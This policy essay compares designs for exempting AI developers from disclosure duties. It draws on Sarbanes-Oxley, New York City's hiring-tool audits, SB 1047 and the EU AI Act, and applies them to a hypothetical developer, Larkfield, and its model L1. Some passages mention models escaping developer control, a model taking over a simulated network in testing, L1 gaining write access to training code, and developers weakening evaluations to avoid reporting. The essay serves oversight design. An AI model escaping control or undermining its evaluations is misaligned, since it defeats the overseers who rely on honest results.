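Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes listed companies report whether their internal financial controls work, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The company's outside auditor must test the controls too. Much of the cost is fixed, so the burden relative to size is greatest for small companies, according to *The Debt-Equity Choice* (2016), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

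The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) postponed the outside audit requirement several times between 2003 and 2008 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by directors or other insiders) below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the audit, although their managers still have to report.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, asked whether some companies deliberately stayed below $75 million. No company would admit this, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence.

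The simplest sign that companies are staying below a threshold on purpose is a cluster just under it, which economists call bunching. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each $5 million band of public float normally contains about 100 companies. If 130 companies have a float between $70 million and $75 million, and only 75 have one between $75 million and $80 million, some have probably kept their float down to stay under the $75 million threshold. The evidence is stronger if the cluster did not exist before the rule, because an ordinary feature of the stock market would have appeared in earlier years too.

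Exemptions can also change what companies do as they near the threshold. Gao and colleagues found that companies with a reason to stay small invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, and released more bad news. The bad news is surprising because managers usually want a high share price, but a company measures its float only once a year, and a lower price on that day can keep it exempt.

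None of this was illegal, and more inspections would not have stopped it, because the companies really were below $75 million. They were responding to the exemption itself. Managers could have had other reasons to pay out cash or cancel a project, so the whole pattern is stronger evidence than any single part of it.

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exemption from the outside audit saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. It also estimates that exempt companies earned $719 million less because some of them reported that their controls worked when they didn't, and then left the problems unfixed. On these figures, the exemption had a net cost of $331 million.

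The figure for losses is less certain than the one for audit fees, which are on record, because it depends on an estimate of how many companies had problems that went undetected without an auditor. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that exempting small companies obviously saves money. It is also relevant to the confidential summaries that AI developers send to California, because the exempt companies still had to report on their own controls, and without an outside check some of those reports were wrong.

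### Hiring software in New York City

The hiring law, Local Law 144, is the closest parallel to the AI disclosure laws. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process, which no outsider can see.

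For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the reports a few months after the law took effect. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers.

Wright and colleagues argue that these numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have a bad audit that it prefers not to publish, or a good one posted where the public can't find it. They call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing report is lawful.

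The compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 10% did, about 39 had to report, and the 18 reports would mean a compliance rate of 46%. If 80% did, about 313 had to report, and the rate would be under 6%. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that all 18 employers were covered. DeVito and colleagues could calculate a rate for clinical trials because they could use the register to count the trials that had to report.

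When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them, some of whom may well have been right. One employer that used these tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is lawful and may even be what the city wanted.

Some employers appear to have withheld audits because the results were bad. The audits compare how often a tool selects each group, and by a common rule of thumb a group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market miss the 80% mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish it. The interviews don't show how often this happened, but employers may have feared that publishing a bad ratio could help somebody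 sue them for discrimination, which would cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

### What the state audit added

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

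The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144 and received very few. The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to see why, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had not investigated why complaints were so rare, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

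This is plainly weak enforcement, but it doesn't show how the exemption worked. The city found all 32 companies through the audits they had already published, so its check could find faults in those audits but could not identify employers that had published none, including any that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence would have been hard to find, because so few complaint calls worked and the department did not check employers without reports. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, the department declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

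Part of the disagreement is over whether the department may investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 more positions and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, some of whom could presumably determine whether a hiring tool is covered.

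More staff would help, but they would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives to its software. The exemption's vague boundary further weakened enforcement by making breaches hard to prove, and the department brought too few cases to establish where the boundary was.

### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

The statistical method for catching companies just below a threshold won't work for frontier AI because there are too few developers. In the invented example above, where 100 companies in the band is normal, chance alone would produce 130 or more well under 1% of the time. If two developers a year would normally train a model just below the computing threshold, chance alone would produce five or more in about one year in 19, so even a large excess would prove little. Six or seven releases are also too few to calculate a meaningful compliance rate.

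There are so few frontier developers that a regulator doesn't need statistics and could ask each one for a list of its models and claimed exemptions. The New York students, by contrast, had to search hundreds of websites. The lists would supply the denominator that the hiring law lacks, but DeVito and colleagues' results suggest that some developers may not answer unless somebody enforces the duty.

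Avoiding the requirement is probably easier for an AI developer than it was for the companies that Gao and colleagues studied, which gave up investment and depressed their own share price to escape an audit. Larkfield would only have to sell L1's findings instead of access to L1. But journalists and competitors watch nearly everything a frontier developer does in public, while a company worth $74 million can go unnoticed among thousands of others.

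The environmental figures apply least well to frontier AI. Exempting 95% of reviews is tolerable when most of them concern small projects such as sheds. Frontier models are few, and lawmakers singled them out because any of them might be dangerous, so whether an exemption is right in the worst case matters more than whether it is right on average.

That makes an extraordinary-circumstances clause attractive for AI, but Macondo shows how one can be badly drafted. A clause that ended an exemption when a model showed "unprecedented" cyber abilities would have covered Claude Mythos Preview when it first took over the British institute's simulated network. It would not cover an equally dangerous model with the same ability a year later. The clause should name the ability itself, such as completing a network attack of a given difficulty without human help. Someone other than the developer should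 also check whether the model has that ability, since even MMS officials, who were not drilling the well themselves, mistook a dangerous plan for an ordinary one.

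## Would risk tiers or case-by-case decisions work better?

A law could replace a list of exempt deployments with risk tiers for models, requiring more disclosure in the higher tiers, or it could let an authority decide about each deployment separately. Under a list like California's, Larkfield's duties change when L1 gets a new kind of user, even if L1 stays the same, whereas under tiers they would change only when L1 or the company changed.

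### Sorting by computing power, company size or capability

Computing power is the easiest criterion to apply. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. Larkfield can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The European Commission asks companies to report the number to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. The Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation.

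But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53's predecessor, accepted that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations could turn out too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 might also prove harmless, and testing them might make little sense once models a thousand times larger exist.

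The committee also found a problem with how the bill treated fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model through further training. Under the bill, fine-tuning produced a new model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. But OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, according to a leak, or 65 million times as many. The leak may be wrong, and different behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, a threshold this high would miss a small amount of fine-tuning that removed L1's safeguards. The EU can partly address dangerous models below its own threshold because, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, it can designate smaller models directly.

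Company size mostly measures who can afford the paperwork. SB 53 measures size by revenue, but Singer and colleagues still list which companies to cover among California's open design questions. Anthropic has suggested a broader test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company published a framework in June 2026 and has shared a draft federal bill based on it with members of Congress. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Baker Botts attributes these financial limits to the framework, so the draft bill may set different ones.

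The spending test could matter a great deal for in-house models. Suppose an investor-funded company spends $3 billion a year on research and has no revenue. It would escape California's duties for large developers, but Anthropic's framework would cover it based on spending alone. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, relies on revenue instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a revenue threshold for frontier developers among the draft's changes to the state model.

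Anthropic's bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish reports on new ones and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Quartz (2026) reports that the June framework also covered a fourth risk, AI that speeds up AI development. Baker Botts doesn't list it among the grounds for halting a model, although it is the risk most closely tied to internal use. The bill is an early, private draft, so this may change.

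Capability tiers come closest to measuring danger, and developers already use them in their own frameworks. In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex's "high" cybersecurity rating required. If a law tied disclosure to a tier like this, companies and regulators would similarly argue about whether a report was due.

### Why capability tiers are circular

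Suppose a law requires Larkfield to publish L1's evaluation only if L1 can take over a simulated company network. Larkfield would still have to evaluate L1 to find out whether it must publish. The risk tier would therefore save Larkfield the cost of publishing a report but not the cost of testing, which is usually much larger.

The circularity also gives Larkfield a reason to test badly. Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, a developer that runs the test once has a 70% chance of seeing no success and owing no report. With ten attempts, the chance is

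0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Larkfield could also give L1 a small computing budget, or test the version with all its safeguards on. None of this would require a false statement. A developer that didn't test at all would do best, unless the law put untested models in the highest tier.

Lawmakers can avoid this circularity by requiring every developer above a computing threshold to run the same tests, and tiering only disclosure. Each developer would test a version of its model with minimal safeguards, using a fixed number of attempts and a fixed budget. The results would determine how much the developer disclosed and to whom. The threshold can be crude because it affects only who has to test.

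Capability tiers work only if someone outside the company also sees the low scores. If Larkfield put L1 in the lowest tier and disclosed nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether L1 had scored low on the test or never taken it. So a lower tier can mean a shorter report, but even the lowest tier needs a short notice to the authority with the scores and the test conditions.

It makes more sense for the tier to determine how much officials receive than for the highest tier simply to require more publication. The public would get a summary in every tier above the lowest. A detailed account of how L1 broke into the network would be the most important result in Larkfield's files, but also the most useful one to a criminal. Universal testing would still be expensive for models that change every week, so the law would need a rule about when to repeat the tests. Larkfield could try to exploit that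 rule, as it could exploit the term "substantially modified".

### How Article 52 handles individual cases

The AI Act combines its computing threshold with a decision on the individual model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines fill in the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission and explains how it estimated the training computation.
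2. It may add arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. It should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and expected use of tools.
3. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
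4. If the Commission intends to refuse, it sends a draft decision first, and the provider can respond and see its file. The final decision gives reasons either way.
5. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves seriously incomplete or misleading.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, which would be a serious flaw in most approval schemes. Here, though, the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, so a slow decision delays the provider and costs it money but doesn't harm the public. Larkfield therefore can't avoid an evaluation for six months by filing a weak argument.

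Developers that have fallen behind are the most likely to benefit. The threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, while the standard set by "the most advanced models" rises every time a better model appears. If Larkfield trained a cheap model with 2 × 10^25 operations in a year when its competitors used a hundred times as much, its argument would be fairly good. The same argument for L1 would almost certainly fail, because L1 is at the frontier and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

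Article 52 offers little help to a developer whose case rests on how it deploys a model. The Commission will not take a model off the systemic-risk list because of its safeguards, since the model still poses the risks that the safeguards are meant to reduce. By the same logic, letting only Larkfield's own engineers use L1 is probably a restriction on access, not a characteristic of the model. Larkfield would have to rely on its other argument, that it has not placed L1 on the market.

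The Commission may also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. Article 52 requires a published list of systemic-risk models, but not of successful applications. If a model isn't listed, an outsider may not know whether the Commission accepted the provider's argument, the model was below the threshold, or the provider never notified the Commission.

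### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

In 2024 California considered exempting individual models, but the developer would have decided whether its model qualified. The first version of SB 1047 called this a "positive safety determination", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the sponsors revised it in April and renamed it the "limited duty exemption".

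To claim the exemption, a developer needed "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked any hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The bill specified that this did not mean certainty. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for later modifications, including fine-tuning. Hazardous capabilities included the ability to enable a chemical weapon attack with mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

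The struck-out text in the Assembly committee's analysis shows two routes to the exemption. Before training, a developer could claim it if it expected the new model to score lower than a suitable existing model on every relevant benchmark and to be no more capable in general. The existing model had to be either exempt or a smaller model that obviously lacked hazardous capabilities. After training, a developer without an exemption had to test its model and could claim one based on the results.

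Either way, the developer had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. After training, it also had to submit its test methods and results. To claim the exemption, Larkfield would therefore have had to disclose its evaluation to the state. SB 53 never requires this of a developer that decides it owes no report. In return, an exempt developer escaped most of the bill's safety duties, such as including a way to shut the model down.

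The bill protected a developer that had wrongly but honestly claimed the exemption before training, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it complied. The protection did not apply if the developer had ignored a danger that another developer had already found in a comparable model.

Business groups criticized the exemption from the start. When developers still had to make the safety determination before training, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's requirements infeasible. It later complained of a "catch-22", because a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified but could not train it until it knew. This was overstated, since the bill let a developer train without an exemption if it took the safety measures, and then test the model. CalChamber had a better point about developers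 at the frontier, who could rarely claim the exemption before training because they had no stronger exempt model to compare theirs with.

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected to the perjury clause, warning of up to four years in prison. Perjury normally requires a statement the speaker knows is false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong should not have been perjury. Still, the worry was reasonable for a manager asked to sign a prediction about a model that did not exist yet.

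The comparison route had another weakness. If Larkfield obtained an exemption and three competitors claimed theirs because their models were weaker than L1, a mistake about L1 would have undermined all four exemptions. Under the bill, a company that relied on an unreasonable exemption still had to meet its duties, but the bill did not explain how the competitors could know that Larkfield's was unreasonable.

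In June 2024 the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption. It repeated the catch-22 objection and also argued that, because the bill was based on the assumption that models above the computing threshold were inherently risky, it made little sense to free some of them from every duty. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted the change at the June 18 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). CalChamber's representative acknowledged that the new structure was more straightforward but objected to its "arbitrary thresholds".

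Her complaint illustrates a drawback of removing the exemption, which left the computing threshold as the only way to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A company training a model well behind the frontier lost a cheap way to show that its model was safe, and the public gained little from the extra paperwork. The committee could have kept the testing and notice requirements and lifted only the other duties for models that passed. The sponsors dropped the perjury penalty in August, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

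### Accuracy and its price

The best reason for case-by-case decisions is that an official who looks at one deployment can notice things that no list would include, such as a testing institute whose largest customer is a weapons manufacturer. But the official learns most of the facts from the developer, and a decision based on Larkfield's own selection of benchmarks may be no more accurate than a good rule.

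Slow case-by-case decisions are a problem mainly when the developer can't proceed without one. If Larkfield needed permission before giving L1 to testers, a slow authority would postpone the tests that the law is supposed to encourage. Article 52 avoids this by letting the developer go ahead under the full duties in the meantime. This would also work for most deployments, but not when publishing the report would itself cause the harm, because the report can't be withdrawn once competitors have read it. In those cases, the developer could file the report confidentially while the authority decides whether it should be published.

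Staffing is harder to fix. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Zhang Ying (2026), a commentator for China's Internet Law Review, reports that the AI Office sent its first confirmed requests for information to more than 30 providers in August. Reading the answers alone will take a lot of expert time. New York's small DIGIT office could not decide a hundred cases a year with written reasons and a right of reply.

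Individual decisions also invite lobbying. The same few companies would apply repeatedly, each decision could be worth millions to them, and some officials might hope to work for them later. Lists attract lobbyists too, as the negotiations over SB 53 showed, but a legislature debates a list in public and applies it to everyone. An official who accepts Larkfield's argument favours one company, and nobody else may hear about it.

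Under case-by-case decisions, two companies with nearly identical models could be treated differently, even without favouritism, because one hired better lawyers or applied a year earlier. Written reasons help, but only if other companies can read them. The authority could publish a short version of each decision with the trade secrets removed, and after ten or twenty decisions developers would have something close to a list of which deployments qualify for an exemption.

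### A mixed design

A law can combine a list with a few case-by-case decisions. One version has five parts, each with a precedent or an advocate.

California's law already exempts access for testers and small updates. Kaplow's argument about rules and standards supports a short list of exemptions that settles such frequent, similar cases in advance and leaves out unusual ones. Ordinary internal use could go on the list too.

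Developers would notify the authority each time they claimed an exemption. The precedent is the EU's register of claims that an AI system is not high-risk. For frontier models, Larkfield would send the authority one page naming the exemption and explaining why it applies.

To handle unusual risk, the authority could cancel an exemption if a deployment showed a listed danger sign, such as L1 completing a network attack of a given difficulty or gaining write access to training code. American environmental agencies use extraordinary-circumstances clauses for this purpose, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models is similar.

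**An expiry date** goes further than the regular reviews that LawAI's staff recommend, because the exemption ends unless lawmakers renew it. SB 1047 had the opposite default for its computing threshold, which stayed in force if the Frontier Model Division failed to adopt a new figure by 2027. If a legislature is too busy to review an exemption, the result should be more disclosure.

Where a developer objects only to publication, it could report its results confidentially to the government. California and Illinois already take this approach for internal use, and both Charnock and colleagues and ARI want to expand it. A developer that fears theft or imitation has a good reason not to publish a result, but that fear doesn't justify withholding it from an official who can store it securely.

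The cost would be modest. Take the earlier invented figures of 100 claims a year, two hours per notice and 40 hours per full decision. If officials examine ten claims closely, the total is

100 × 2 + 10 × 40 = 600 hours

or about a third of one person's working year, against 4,000 hours for deciding every claim individually. The design still has weaknesses. It has the most parts to learn, an expiry date gives lobbyists a fresh opportunity every few years, and an official can override only what somebody reports. If Larkfield sent no notice, the authority might not know that there was anything to examine, though Larkfield would then have broken a clear rule instead of merely interpreting a vague one.

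### The four designs compared

The entries below are judgements, because nobody has compared these designs in practice. "Risk tiers" refers to the better version of that design, in which every model above a computing threshold is tested.

| Design | Predictability | Fit to risk | Cost to the authority | Ease of avoidance | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | High, except for terms such as "primary purpose" | Poor for rare dangers within a safe category | Very low | Easy: rearrange the deployment | Slow: usually needs a new law |
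| Risk tiers | High for computing power, lower for scores near a limit | Good for what a model can do, poor for what its users allow it to do | Moderate: somebody must check the tests | Moderate: test weakly or tune the model to the test | Fairly fast if a regulator can change the limits |
| Individual decisions | Low until there are published decisions | Potentially the best, if the evidence is good | High | Hard for a developer that applies, easy for one that stays silent | Immediate, but only for the next case |
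| Mixed design | Fairly high, except for the override | Good for dangers that somebody has listed | Low to moderate | Harder than with a list, because a false notice leaves evidence | Immediate for the override, regular for the list |

Tiers are the strongest alternative to the mixed design. They remove many of the incentives to relabel a deployment, since selling L1's findings or calling a customer a tester would not change L1's tier. But they treat a model that tidies up meeting notes the same as one that rewrites training code. The two designs could be combined by making a tier one of the triggers for the override.

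### A model used only internally

Suppose Larkfield uses L1 for two years to write L2's training code and gives no outsider access. A plain list that exempts internal use would let Larkfield disclose nothing. California avoids that result only because a separate clause requires confidential summaries.

Risk tiers would do much better. L1 is far above any computing threshold, so Larkfield would have to test it, and if it could take over a network, officials would get the full results whether or not L1 had customers. The law would have to require the tests before extensive use begins, because a trigger tied to sale would never take effect. Zhang expects regulators to develop a category of "quasi-providers" with duties during training and evaluation, which would supply an earlier trigger. But the tier would not determine whether L1 could start training runs without permission.

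If an official decided each case individually, Larkfield would submit its tests and describe L1's permissions, and the official could weigh both. The decision would soon be out of date if Larkfield retrained L1 every week, so the official would have to attach conditions, such as requiring Larkfield to reapply before giving L1 new permissions. The official could review L1 and set these conditions only if Larkfield applied.

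Under the mixed design, internal use is on the list and Larkfield sends a notice. The notice must mention that L1 can write to L2's training code, which triggers the override. Larkfield must then give the detailed results to officials, but not to the public, because the risks of theft and imitation are good reasons not to publish them. The mixed design works best here because it bases disclosure on the fact that makes L1 dangerous in-house and doesn't force Larkfield to publicize the model. Larkfield could still avoid the override by lying in the notice, until an inspector or an employee exposed the lie.

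### A preview for fifty partner companies

Suppose Larkfield gives L1 to fifty selected companies so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. The closest real case is Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a similar number of organisations. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that developers used to restrict access mainly for commercial reasons, whereas Anthropic wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Those are reasonable grounds for limiting access, but they don't clearly justify withholding an evaluation report.

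Fifty vetted partners are also less safe than they sound. If each one independently had a 1% chance of letting an attacker use its account during the preview (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such breach would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

California's list clearly requires Larkfield to publish a report, because the partners use L1 for their own work. A list that exempted releases to fewer than 100 users would just as clearly exempt this one, and that would be wrong. Tiers would require the same disclosure as for general sale, which is roughly right, since the fifty companies get the same abilities as the public would. But tiers would ignore the one thing that is special about the preview, which is that the partners need time to repair their software before attackers learn what L1 can find.

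Case-by-case decisions suit this case better than the other one. Such previews are rare, the partners already know about L1, and an official could let Larkfield publish a summary immediately and withhold the details of particular attacks for 60 days. But the official would have to decide within a few weeks, or the repairs would be finished first.

The mixed design reaches nearly the same result without a special decision. A partner preview is not on the short list, so Larkfield has to publish a report at launch. It sends the sensitive details to the authority confidentially and publishes them once the partners have fixed the flaws. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview shows that a report at launch is feasible. The advantage over California's current law is small, because SB 53 already lets developers redact such details. For a preview like this one, California could keep its list and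 require Larkfield to publish the redacted passages once the danger has passed.
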